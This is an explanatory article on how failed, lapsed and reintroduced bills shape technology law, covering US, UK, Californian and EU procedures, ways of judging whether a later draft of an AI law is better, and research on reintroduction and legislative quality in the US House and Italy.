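# How Failed and Reintroduced Bills Shape the Quality of Technology Law

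## What happens to a bill that fails, and how does it come back?

A bill is a proposed law that a legislature must take through a fixed set of stages before it becomes law. Usually both chambers must approve the same text, and a president, monarch or governor must then give assent. Most bills never become law. In the US Congress, an extreme case, members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, an article by the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson.

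A bill's failure is often temporary. A bill lapses when the time for passing it runs out, but its sponsor can reintroduce it as a new bill, with the same text or a changed one. Someone may also write a successor bill, which addresses the same problem and responds to the earlier bill's failure. Technology laws often come about this way. Britain's rules on self-driving vehicles, California's law on the most advanced AI models and the European Union's AI Act all followed versions that were abandoned or heavily rewritten.

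Repeated attempts to pass a bill might produce better law, since each one allows more time, more evidence and another look at the wording. They might also produce worse law. Drafters tend to start from the last text, and a poor early choice can survive simply because it has become hard to change, a problem known as entrenchment. Much depends on procedure, which determines how much of the old bill the next drafters start with.

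### Congress: too many bills, two years

Congress has little time for each bill. In the first eight months of 2026, members introduced 6,128 measures, committees sent 518 back to their chambers for a possible vote, and Congress enacted 34 public laws, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). The House sat for about 378 hours in that period. If it had divided those hours equally among the 3,921 measures its own members introduced, each would have had less than six minutes.

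About one in seven of the 6,128 measures could never have become law, because they were resolutions that only express an opinion or govern Congress's own affairs. The round figure of 10,000 is out of date. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, which counts resolutions as well as bills, lists about 11,000 introductions in 2009–10 and more than 19,000 in 2023–24, while the number completed stayed near 300. By that count, the share completed fell from roughly one in 35 to one in 70.

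Most failed bills never get a vote because no committee acts on them. Each new bill normally goes to a committee, whose chair decides which bills get a hearing or a markup (the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it onward). The Congressional Research Service notes in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that committees receive far more bills than they can examine in detail. According to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026), 87% of bills in the current Congress, which began in January 2025, had gone to a committee and had no further action by 2 December 2026, and 149 had become law. A failure of this kind is weak evidence about the quality of a bill's text, because in most cases no committee examined it.

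A bill that leaves committee still needs limited floor time, which the majority party's leaders allocate in the House. In the Senate, a minority can hold up a bill by filibuster, extended debate that usually takes three-fifths of senators to end. A chamber can also vote a bill down or "lay it on the table", which permanently rejects it without a direct vote on its substance.

A president can also stop a bill by vetoing it. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or reject a bill, and Congress can override a rejection only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so the veto mostly affects bills before they pass, as members change the text to something the president will accept. The tally for January to August 2026 shows no vetoes, but this doesn't mean the president had little influence on the wording.

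Congress must pass a bill before the final adjournment of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced (Hudiburg, *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties*, 2025). Otherwise the bill dies, even if a committee has approved it, unless someone reintroduces it (Office of Senator Bingaman, *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed*, 2010). A reintroduced bill gets a new number, which makes its history harder to trace. Congress could let bills carry over, as it does with treaties, which stay before the Senate for any number of Congresses until the Senate acts or the president withdraws them.

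News From The States reported in *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list* (2026) that the present Congress ends in early January 2027, when control passes from Republicans to Democrats. Sponsors of many thousands of pending bills will then have to start over before new committee chairs.

### Westminster: sessions, elections and the carry-over motion

Bills in the UK Parliament face two deadlines, prorogation and dissolution. Prorogation ends a session, which usually lasts about a year. The same MPs then return, and the King's Speech announces a new programme of bills. Dissolution ends the parliament itself, which can last up to five years, and a general election follows. According to the Institute for Government's *Dissolution of parliament*, all unfinished bills fall at dissolution, but the government can choose to save some at prorogation.

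The government can keep an unfinished bill alive into the next session with a carry-over motion. Until about 2000, practically every unfinished bill fell at the end of a session and ministers had to start it again. The Commons adopted carry-over as an experiment in 2002 and made it permanent in 2004. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Carrying over Bills* (2024), the guide that government drafters use, lists the conditions. Only a minister can move the motion, and only for a government bill, so backbenchers' bills don't qualify. The bill must have started in the Commons. MPs can carry it over only once, and it lapses twelve months after its first reading unless they agree to an extension. They extended the deadline for the Online Safety Bill twice, the second time to the end of October 2023. The House of Lords has no standing rule on carry-over and decides case by case. By August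 2024 it had used the procedure four times.

*Carry-over of public bills* (Kelly, 2017) records how MPs disagreed at the time about what a forced restart does to a bill. The Modernisation Committee, the group of MPs that proposed carry-over, wanted bills to have longer in committee and so get more thorough scrutiny. Oliver Heald, for the Conservatives, accepted that sending an identical bill back to the beginning could waste time, but feared that ministers would draft bills less carefully without an annual cut-off. Eric Forth, another Conservative, saw the deadline as one of the last controls on a government that he thought already legislated too much. Ministers have since also had to consider that a carried-over bill takes up time in the next session that they could have spent on something new.

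A carry-over motion lapses at a general election because one Parliament cannot bind its successor. Three motions from early 2017 lapsed when the government called a snap election, including one for the Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill, which contained Britain's first attempt at rules on insuring self-driving cars. Hybrid bills, which combine general law with effects on particular people or places, are exempt, so a bill for a Holocaust memorial in Westminster survived the 2024 election.

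The "wash-up" is the period between the announcement of an election and the end of the parliament, when ministers try to save what bills they can. They need the opposition's cooperation because there is no time to overcome objections. Party managers settle in private which bills, or parts of bills, go through, according to The Conversation's *Parliament was in the middle of discussing some very important laws*. Ministers often have to give up part of a bill. In 2017 they removed over half the clauses of a finance bill to get it passed. Of the 24 government bills that succeeded in that session, 13 passed on the last sitting day, according to an Institute for Government analysis reported in *IfG issues scrutiny warning over ‘wash-up’ legislation* (Johnstone, 2017).

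BBC News' *Which laws were passed in final days of Parliament?* lists the bills that passed in the two-day wash-up of 2024. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill was among them. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill failed, although MPs had already carried it over once and extended its deadline to December. A peer who backed a leasehold reform bill that also passed called it "suboptimal" but "the only game in town". An approaching election can therefore lead to a rushed, weaker law as well as a failed bill.

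Ministers can also choose to drop a bill. In June 2023 they withdrew one on the welfare of kept animals, which MPs had carried over the year before.

### California and the European Union

California's legislature works in two-year sessions that begin in December of even-numbered years and end, under the state constitution, on 30 November two years later. A bill from the first year can carry over into the second if it passes the chamber where it started by 31 January. The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in September 2024, legislators had not overridden a veto since 1979. Many bills pass in the last days of August, so in the second year a veto tends to come when the session is practically over, and reviving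 the bill then means introducing a new one in the next session.

A vetoed bill is more useful to anyone drafting a successor than one that lapses, because the governor has to return it with objections. The next drafter then knows what at least one essential decision-maker disliked. A bill that expires because a committee chair never took it up usually leaves no such record.

An election alone does not kill a proposed law in the European Union. The Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, never dissolves, and a newly elected European Parliament can take up the old one's unfinished files. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council amend it until they agree on one text. Negotiators do much of this in closed three-way meetings known as trilogues. The procedure allows up to three readings, and a proposal dies if Parliament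 rejects the Council's version at second reading or if the final conciliation talks fail.

An EU proposal can stay alive for years while much of its wording changes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024 under the same procedure. When a proposal fails, the Commission often withdraws it. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement.

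### What has to be done again

How much work a returning bill repeats depends on whether it lapsed. The difference is clearest at Westminster, where a bill can return either way.

| | Carried over to the next session | Lapsed, then reintroduced |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Must be identical, apart from printing corrections | Free to change |
| First and second reading | Pass without a vote | Start again |
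| Committee | Resumes at the clauses it had not reached | Starts again, with a new committee |
| Pending amendments | Officials reprint them | Members must submit them again |
| Approval of spending | Still applies | MPs must give it again |
| Ministers' human rights statement | Needs renewing | Needs renewing |

Whether a bill is carried over or lapses can affect the quality of the law. A carried-over bill keeps its completed stages only if ministers present it in the same terms as before. A government that has changed its mind about the design must either amend the bill during its remaining stages or write a new one and lose the time saved. A lapse removes that constraint. After an election, the new government may bring a lost bill back unchanged, amend it or replace it with something else, according to HSF Kramer's *What happens to Parliament and government leading up to the general election?*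 (2024).

When a bill lapses, it loses its formal progress, but much else remains, including text that later bills can copy. In the mid-1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed a car safety bill that stalled in committee despite having twelve co-sponsors. Early the next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill, which used much of Ribicoff's language, and got it passed as the 1966 vehicle safety act.

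Casas, Denny and Wilkerson estimated how often this happens using text reuse, a method that finds matching passages in different bills. Across two decades of lawmaking, about half of the bills that became law did so inside another bill, as "hitchhikers". A count of failed bills therefore overstates how many ideas fail. Their estimate covers only whole bills that another bill absorbed within the same Congress, so it leaves out partial borrowing and wording that passes from one Congress to the next. Reuse between Congresses matters most for reintroduction.

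The evidence that insurers and motoring groups sent to the committee on the 2017 vehicle bill also remained public after the bill fell, though a later committee had to gather its own. Contacts are harder to document, but the officials and campaigners who worked on the first attempt presumably still know one another, and know who objected to which clause, for as long as they stay in their jobs.

Political commitments can outlast a change of government. Labour had supported the Conservatives' Tobacco and Vapes Bill, which fell in the 2024 wash-up, and introduced its own version that November. Such promises are not legally binding, which is why ministers tend to repeat them when carrying a bill over. When the government moved to carry over the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in April 2026, the minister told the Commons that it remained "absolutely committed" to the bill (Hansard, *Public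 Office (Accountability) Bill (Carry-over)*, 2026).

### Three kinds of churn

Legislative churn is the repeated failure, return, rewriting and early amendment of legislation on one subject. It covers three processes that give lawmakers quite different chances to learn.

In lapse and return, a bill dies and a new one follows months or years later. Britain's vehicle bills are examples, as are SB 1047 and its successor, although SB 1047 was vetoed and the British bills ran out of time. By the time the new bill is written, new people are involved and new facts are available. Drafters can start over, though few do.

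When a bill is redrafted within one procedure, there is no gap between versions. The EU AI Act is the main example. The proposal never failed, the institutions kept working from the same base text, and every change needed the agreement of negotiators who already had positions to defend.

Amendment after enactment means changing a law that has already passed, sometimes before its main duties take effect. By then companies may have spent money on complying, so a correction has costs that changing a bill does not. If the law has been in force for a while, lawmakers can also see how it worked, which committee evidence on a bill cannot show them.

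The number of drafts means little without knowing which process produced them. A proposal in Brussels can go through dozens of versions without failing, while a member of Congress can reintroduce the same bill five times without changing a word.

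## How can one tell whether a later draft is better than an earlier one?

Comparing two drafts fairly means asking the same questions of both. Four tests cover most of what matters in technology law:

- Clarity: can a company tell whether the law covers it?
- Fit: does the law cover what legislators meant it to cover? A rule that covers other things as well is over-inclusive, and a rule that misses some of its targets is under-inclusive.
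- Workability: can companies carry out the duty, and can a regulator enforce it?
- Adaptability: can officials update the detail without a new statute?

These tests condense lists by legal scholars. Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) sets out six requirements for legal definitions and traces most of them to higher law. The EU's principle of proportionality, for example, forbids measures that go further than their aim requires, which counts against definitions that cover too much. US courts can strike down a law so vague that people have to guess what it means. Sun, Parker and colleagues reached similar criteria in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) after reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They wanted a non-specialist official to be able to decide from the text alone whether something is in scope.

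### Measuring clarity and fit

One way to measure clarity is to give several people the same text and see whether they reach the same answer. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) did this with the 2021 first draft of the EU's AI Act. That draft banned a few uses of AI, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, required some others to disclose that they were AI, and left the rest alone. Two computer scientists and a lawyer separately classified 514 German AI products and projects. All three agreed without discussion on 311 (60.5%), while random answers would have matched about 26% of the time. They could not settle another 21 cases, mostly because the draft left it unclear what counted as a "safety component" or as "interaction" with a person.

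The researchers considered 60.5% high because the product descriptions weren't written with the Act in mind. A company classifying its own product would know more about it but might not have a lawyer and two computer scientists to discuss the classification.

People still had trouble applying the final text of the AI Act. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a large industrial company to classify their own AI systems with a web tool based on the Act. People in the first group struggled with the terms "safety component" and even "AI system", and only half of those who answered felt confident using the tool on their own. In the second group, 21 of 67 had difficulty with particular questions. The help they opened most often was explanations of terms and practical examples, so guidance can provide some clarity without changing the law. However,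 *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out that it will usually be obvious whether a system is AI, because most of the systems in question learn from data.

The share of unclear cases fell between two other German studies, but this doesn't show that the Act became clearer, because the samples differed and the later study used a language model for much of the sorting. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) found that 40% of over 100 company systems could not be classified with confidence under the drafts then in negotiation. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) found the same for 69 of 628 start-ups, or 11%. A test of whether the wording had become clearer would have to classify the same products under both texts. Hauer and colleagues suggested repeating their method on the final version for this kind of reason.

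Fit is harder to measure because it depends on the law's purpose. Of the start-ups that the appliedAI Institute for Europe could classify, 25.4% had a high-risk product, while the European Commission had forecast that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. These figures aren't directly comparable because the institute counted each start-up by its riskiest product, which pushes the share up. Even a share above the forecast would show over-inclusion only if the extra products didn't need regulating.

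A fair test of fit should also cover a law's whole scope definition, meaning all the wording that decides which products, people or companies it applies to, including its lists and exemptions. According to *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), the definition of AI in the regulation's first draft covered almost all software. But Schuett, in an updated version of his paper, thought the definition mattered little by itself, because the heavy duties applied only to listed high-risk uses.

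### Whether the duty works, and whether it lasts

A law can be clear about whom it covers and still demand something impossible. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws, nearly all American, on labelling AI-generated content. Seventeen covered anything made with AI to any degree. Many spelling and grammar checkers use AI, sometimes without the writer's knowledge, so a writer could unknowingly break such a rule.

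Labels can also be easy to remove. OpenAI developed a hidden watermark for text but never deployed it, partly for that reason. California's SB 942, which passed, requires labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The feasibility qualifier makes the duty possible to carry out but will lead to arguments about what is feasible. Many of the texts lacked enforcement provisions, and 22 of the 43 mentioned no penalty.

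Regulators also need a way to check compliance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major AI framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a system meets it. A later draft that clarifies its definitions without filling these gaps has improved only in clarity.

Adaptability usually depends on delegated powers, which let a minister, agency or commission change details of the law without a new statute. The 2021 draft of the AI Act listed the techniques that counted as AI and let the European Commission update the list. In *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*, Boone (2023) thought this made the draft more future-proof but less certain, and objected that the Commission could change the Act's reach without a proper legislative debate. He preferred a broad, clear definition that only legislators could alter.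 Sun and colleagues would set the outer limits in the statute and the detailed categories in secondary rules.

The Act's list of high-risk uses follows the layered approach. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how the Commission can add or change uses. But Hauer and colleagues noted that under the 2021 draft, the Commission could add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if it was at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding a use outside those areas would have required new legislation.

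### Method, capability, use or number

Drafters can define a technology in four main ways, and each tends to do well on some of the tests and badly on others.

| Basis of the definition | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Software that uses machine learning | Developers can check it easily | Covers harmless products and may date |
| Capability | Machines that can move physical objects | Survives a change of method | Covers vending machines as well as industrial robots |
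| Use | Software that ranks job applicants | Stays close to the harm | Misses new uses, and one product can have several |
| Numerical proxy | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers can count | The number only stands in for risk |

The judgements on method, capability and use follow Schuett, who found that defining any of the three worked better than defining "AI" itself. He recommended combining them, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that rely on a particular kind of machine learning. Each added condition excludes some harmless products, but it also gives companies another way to avoid the rule, since a product must meet every condition to be covered.

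The usual numerical proxy in AI law is a compute threshold, a scope test based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks, when their training passes 10²⁵ operations. The test is clear to anyone who can count the operations, but it may become a worse proxy over time, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The threshold is easy to update if someone has the power to change it.

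### Two definitions and ten products

Suppose legislators want makers of software to test it for errors, so that people don't miss out on a job, a loan or a home because the software misjudged them. Their first bill, Draft A, defines its scope by method: "A covered system is software that uses machine learning." The bill lapses. Draft B defines scope by use: "A covered system is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to someone deciding who gets a job, a loan or a rented home."

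The table applies both drafts to the same ten products at two points three years apart. By the second point, every maker has added machine learning to its product. The CV ranker and the loan scorer have also become agents, programs that carry out a whole task themselves, and they accept or reject applicants without a person deciding.

| Product at the start | Should the law cover it? | A at first | B at first | A later | B later |
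|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker (machine learning) | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Missed |
| Loan scorer (machine learning) | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Missed |
| Video interview rater (machine learning) | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Tenant scorer (hand-written rules) | Yes | Missed | Right | Right | Right |
| Program choosing who sees job adverts (machine learning) | Yes | Right | Missed | Right | Missed |
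| Music recommender (machine learning) | No | Wrongly covered | Right | Wrongly covered | Right |
| Spam filter (machine learning) | No | Wrongly covered | Right | Wrongly covered | Right |
| Weather forecaster (machine learning) | No | Wrongly covered | Right | Wrongly covered | Right |
| Housing waiting list in date order (hand-written rules) | No | Right | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered |
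| Payroll calculator (hand-written rules) | No | Right | Right | Wrongly covered | Right |
| Wrong inclusions / omissions | | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 3 |

At first Draft B is plainly better, because both drafts miss one harmful product but B wrongly covers two fewer harmless ones. Three years later Draft A wrongly covers five harmless products, while Draft B wrongly covers one and misses three harmful ones. B still makes fewer errors, but that doesn't settle which law is better. Let *w* be how bad it is to burden a harmless product and *m* how bad it is to miss a harmful one. Draft A's errors now add up to 5*w* and Draft B's to *w* + 3*m*, so A is the better law if *m* is more than a third larger than *w*, as many people would say it is.

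Adding the words "or that makes such a decision itself" to Draft B would bring it back to one error of each kind. If officials have delegated power to make this change, it might take months. Otherwise it would require another bill, which could lapse like the first.

Draft B is also less clear, which the table doesn't show. A maker can tell whether its product uses machine learning, but under Draft B it has to know what its customers do with the results. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found this problem in real products, such as software for predicting breakdowns that might be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine.

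The result also depends on which products are on the list. With more spam filters, Draft A would look worse. Hauer and colleagues had a similar problem, because companies had entered their own projects in the database and 98 of the 160 high-risk systems were medical devices.

### Clearer but weaker

The four tests don't measure a law's strength, which depends on how much it requires, whom it covers, and what happens to those who break it. A bill that only required one company to file one form would be weak, even though it would be clear and easy to enforce.

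Drafters often make a bill clearer by removing its contested parts. Some people consider this an improvement, arguing that a narrow duty a regulator enforces protects more people than a broad one nobody can apply, that companies outside the bill's scope save the cost of finding out whether it covers them, and that legislators can add more once the basic system works. A weaker bill may also be the only one that can pass.

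Others see a loss, because better wording elsewhere does little to make up for deleting a duty that would have prevented the harm. Legislators may not return to the subject for years, and the companies left out of the first law will resist its extension. A weak law can also reduce existing protection. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) warned that the first draft, despite its extraordinarily broad scope, might deregulate more than it regulated, because EU rules would override stricter national ones.

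The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether the dropped duties would have worked and how soon legislators would return to the subject, and partly about how to weigh a certain small gain against an uncertain larger one. Comparing drafts can't settle the second question, but it can avoid hiding it by testing how well both drafts fit the same purpose, normally that of the earlier one. If a later bill drops half of the earlier bill's aims and is judged only by those it kept, its narrower scope will look like better drafting.

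### What caused the improvement?

Even when a second draft does better on every test, the failure of the first may not be the reason. Drafters can learn from a failure, most clearly when a veto comes with reasons, but they learn little when a bill runs out of time. Of the 43 bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues collected, 36 had failed, most of them because a legislative session ended.

Expert review might have produced the same changes without a failure. A heading in the AI Act's first draft covered both identifying people from their bodies and sorting them into categories, but the text beneath it covered only identification. Hauer and colleagues could not classify an advertising screen that sorted passers-by to choose what to show them. By late 2022 negotiators had rewritten the entry without the proposal ever lapsing, and the researchers thought the law would then cover the screen.

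What drafters know about a technology also changes over time. Sun and colleagues traced the definitions of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose wording many AI laws borrow. In 2022 it described an AI model as a representation of the world around a system. By 2024 it also described a model as the component that turns inputs into outputs, which suits chatbots better. Sun and colleagues attribute such shifts more to changes in the technology than to deliberate refinement. The revisions had the benefit of more time and expert attention, but the study found that they also blurred the distinction between a model and the system built around it. The AI Act needs that distinction to divide duties between companies, so the later wording is worse in that respect.

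Finally, an election or a lobbying campaign can shift the balance of power and change a bill for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's argument that industry lobbying won broad exemptions from the AI Act's high-risk rules. An exemption may make a law easier to apply, so a political concession can look like better drafting.

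We can't observe what would have happened if the first bill had survived, but a bill's record offers some clues. If experts proposed a fix before the bill died, the failure probably did not produce the idea, though it may have given legislators a chance to adopt it. If similar bills that never failed changed in the same way at about the same time, the technology is a more likely cause than the failure. A change that answers the objection that killed the bill suggests that the failure caused it, unless the change also suits whoever gained influence in the meantime. More than one of these causes may have shaped the same clause.

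The best evidence that a bill's failure was valuable is a later change that drafters could not have made by amending the first bill. New wording for a definition rarely qualifies, but a new framing of what kind of problem the law addresses often does, because it can require throwing out most of the old text.

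## Do reintroduced bills do better than new ones?

A single bill's record can suggest why its wording changed, and the records of many thousands might show whether failing and being reintroduced usually improves a bill. Political scientists have studied such records, but mostly to find out whether reintroduced bills are more likely to pass than new ones. In the US House of Representatives, reintroduced bills are less likely to pass.

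### Counting the bills that come back

González-Aller (2018), in *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, examined more than 105,000 House bills from 1979 to 2015. She counted a bill as "recycled" if the same member had already introduced one with the same title, ignoring years, punctuation and capitalization. The Teacher Tax Credit Act of 2003, for example, matched the Teacher Tax Credit Act of 2002. She required the same sponsor to avoid matching different members' bills that shared a name but took opposite positions. She started in 1979 because the House had until then limited each bill to 25 cosponsors (members who sign up in support), so other supporters often introduced copies.

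She then estimated how a bill's odds changed with each reintroduction, holding constant the sponsor's party, seniority and committee seats, the number of cosponsors, and whether the bill was minor or prominent. The coefficients below come from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and the last column shows them as changes in odds.

| Outcome | Bills compared | Coefficient | Change in odds per extra introduction |
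|---|---|---|---|
| Committee sends the bill to the House | All | −0.12 | −11% |
| House passes it | All | −0.17 | −16% |
| It becomes law | All | −0.24 | −21% |
| It becomes law | Only those the House passed | −0.16 | −15% |

All four results are statistically significant, but other factors mattered much more. A bill had about three times the odds of leaving committee if its sponsor sat on that committee.

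Members of Congress routinely reintroduce bills. The share of repeats among a member's bills rises over roughly the first six years, and in the tenth year it is about 27%. Long-serving members get more of their new bills passed, but González-Aller found no such gain for their repeated bills. Repeated bills did best in a member's second year. Since a Congress lasts two years, most of those repeats must have been new versions of bills that were still pending.

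Matching by title misses some returning bills. Between 1996 and 2013, Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard repeatedly introduced a bill to protect the jobs and incomes of domestic abuse survivors, best known as the SAFE Act. Its title changed several times, but its substance changed little. González-Aller worked in Roybal-Allard's office in 2013 and helped bring the bill back. Staff sent the previous version to the House's drafting lawyers, who suggested new section titles. Because González-Aller's method matched bills by title, it counted twelve introductions as five separate bills, three of which never returned.

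Matching by title can also hide large changes. *BillSum* (2019), a collection of US bills for training software to write summaries, notes that bills with the same title can have quite different texts, because the title may be generic or a sponsor may have substantially rewritten a returning bill. González-Aller's same-sponsor rule deals with most of the generic titles, but her data can't separate bills that came back unchanged from those that were rewritten, which is the most important difference for the quality of law.

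### Why a lower pass rate doesn't show that reintroduction does harm

A bill can only be reintroduced if it failed, and the easiest bills tend to pass the first time, so a larger share of reintroduced bills are difficult to pass. The negative coefficients therefore don't necessarily mean that reintroducing a bill hurts its chances.

Suppose members introduce 1,000 new bills. A hundred are easy, with a 50% chance of passing at each attempt, and 900 are hard, with a 1% chance. On the first attempt about 59 pass, or 5.9%. If sponsors reintroduce all 941 failed bills unchanged, about 34 pass, or 3.6%. The pass rate falls by more than a third, although no bill's chances have changed. Even if revision raised every hard bill's chance from 1% to 1.5%, the pass rate on the second attempt would be only 4.1%. A lower pass rate for reintroduced bills therefore doesn't show whether reintroduction harms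 a bill's chances, improves them or makes no difference.

González-Aller's models remove some of this effect by accounting for minor bills, which pass easily, and prominent ones. They can't account for everything that makes a bill hard to pass, such as how strongly its opponents feel. Her data on which bills return suggest that this matters. Bills on civil rights, crime, social welfare, labour and health returned most often, and those on defence, public lands, transport and foreign trade least often. She compares this with an earlier count of bills from 1973 to 2002, in which about 10% of public lands bills became law but only 1.3% of social welfare bills did. Bills were also more likely to return if their sponsors were far from the House's political centre.

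Sponsors may also put less work into a returning bill. A congressional aide told González-Aller that when the office didn't expect a reintroduced bill to advance, staff emailed its previous cosponsors but didn't ask the congresswoman to recruit any herself. One member described some bills as placeholders that keep an issue on the agenda. If a sponsor brings a bill back mainly to show voters where she stands, its failure to pass is little evidence of how well it was drafted.

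Selection also works in the opposite direction, because sponsors don't bring back every failed bill. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) identified reintroduced bills from 2003 to 2023 by their reused text, so changes in title were not a problem. Members were more likely to bring back bills that had many cosponsors, especially ones who had signed early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also made reintroduction more likely. *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that covered bills up to 2019, also found that support from the sponsor's own party counted for more.

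Reintroduced bills are probably stronger than failed bills that nobody revives, and harder to pass than the average new bill, so it is difficult to find a fair comparison. The best candidates would be bills that lapsed by accident, for example because of an early election, since their failure is weaker evidence about their merits. Such bills are rare, and Congress has fixed terms, so its bills never lapse because of an early election.

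### Ideas that pass inside other bills

Pass rates also miss "hitchhikers", the many bills that become law inside another bill. An extreme case is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The bill began as a seven-page proposal for mortgage subsidies for service personnel. It was over 900 pages long when it became law (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015, *Cracking the black box of lawmaking*).

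Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp compared each section of the Affordable Care Act with each section of every bill that failed in the same Congress and, according to LegBranch, found hundreds of connections. Some of the act's ideas were much older. The researchers note that the requirement to buy health insurance first appeared in Congress in 1993, in Republican bills written as alternatives to President Clinton's plan. A Democratic majority enacted it 17 years later. A count of bills would record the 1993 proposals as failures and the 2010 law as a mortgage bill that passed.

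A repeated bill can also carry an unrelated proposal into law. Between 1996 and 2008, members of Congress introduced more than twenty bills to make health insurers cover mental health care. In September 2008 the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial industry. Senate leaders then added the rescue to the House's mental health bill, hoping that the bill's popularity would win over some opponents. Both became law as the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act. The mental health provisions had gone through twelve years of redrafting and negotiation, but they passed when they did because of the banking crisis.

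In *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005) found that most proposals were on the agenda only briefly. They defined a proposal as a set of identical or nearly identical bills in one or more Congresses, then traced a random sample of 60 from 1989–90, following each from its first appearance until it passed or disappeared. The short lifespans may partly reflect this definition, since a thoroughly rewritten bill would count as a new proposal.

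The political scientist Jeremy Gelman took seven landmark laws and traced each idea in them back to its first version in Congress. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress* summarises his results. Ideas that waited on the agenda usually did so for only a few years. About 15% of ideas entered at the end of the process, and he could not identify their sponsors. He found no typical route, even among similar kinds of bill. A provision that negotiators add in the last days doesn't get the years of scrutiny that an older part of the same bill may have had, so repeated attempts at passing a bill may not improve every part of it.

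### Short political horizons and poor laws

Elections cause many bills to lapse. They may also affect the quality of law directly by changing what politicians want from a bill. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) models this effect and tests the model on Italy.

Politicians in the model want voters to think them competent. Each has one possible reform and decides whether to pass it. Competent politicians sometimes have a good reform, but incompetent ones never do. Voters can't judge a reform until the civil service implements it. If it does so before the end of the term, a bad reform exposes the politician who passed it. Otherwise, that politician looks like a capable reformer.

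For example, suppose half of all politicians are competent, a competent one has a good reform half the time, and the civil service has a 50% chance of implementing a reform before the term ends. Incompetent politicians will then pass their bad reforms one time in six. At that rate, voters give a politician whose reform is still waiting a 75% chance of being competent, and one who passed nothing a 37.5% chance. An incompetent politician who passes a bad reform is equally likely to be rated at 75%, if it is still waiting, or at zero, if it has been implemented. Her average rating is 37.5%, the same as if she had passed nothing, so she has no reason to change her behaviour.

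If a shorter term cuts the chance of implementation to 25%, incompetent politicians pass their bad reforms 36% of the time because they are less likely to be exposed. If the chance of implementation is above two in three, they pass none.

The model also has a feedback loop. Each new law adds to the civil service's backlog, and beyond some point the backlog slows implementation sharply. Slower implementation makes incompetent politicians harder to detect, so they pass even more bad laws. A brief period of instability can therefore push a country from an efficient state (named after Max Weber) into a lasting inefficient one (named after Franz Kafka). Politicians have little incentive to reverse this, because they build their reputations by passing reforms.

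Italy provided a test. During the Cold War the Christian Democrats led every government, because the second-largest party, the Communists, could not govern in a NATO country. This arrangement collapsed after 1989. Coalitions then changed often, and three of the six parliaments starting with the one that began in 1987 lasted only two years. Gratton and colleagues analysed all 75,865 laws from 1948 to 2016, about 100 million words. They measured quality by four indicators from drafting manuals: sentence length, the number of gerunds (which in Italian often make it unclear who must do what), the use of preambles listing earlier laws, and the number of references to other laws in the main text.

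| | Before 1987 | From 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected career of a member of parliament | 11.5 years | 6.5 years |
| New legislation per quarter | 261,000 words | 475,000 words |
| Average length of a law | 3.7 pages | 12.8 pages |
| Average sentence | 198 characters | 241 characters |
| Gerunds per 1,000 words | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| Laws with a preamble | 37% | 68% |
| References to other laws per 1,000 words | 6.2 | 11.7 |

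The European single market, which began at about the same time, could also have led to more and worse laws. Germany was part of the same market but remained politically stable, and it had no significant jump in the amount of legislation. German laws referred to other laws at a steady rate of about 2.7 times per 1,000 words.

Data on individual members support the proposed mechanism more directly. Gratton and colleagues measured competence by labour-market earnings. Less competent members introduced and passed more poorly drafted texts. In the parliaments that ended early, they introduced 18% more bills per head and passed 30% more laws. Their chance of re-election in those parliaments was 8 to 9 percentage points above average. These comparisons cover only seven parliaments, and earnings are a rough guide to whether someone can write a good law.

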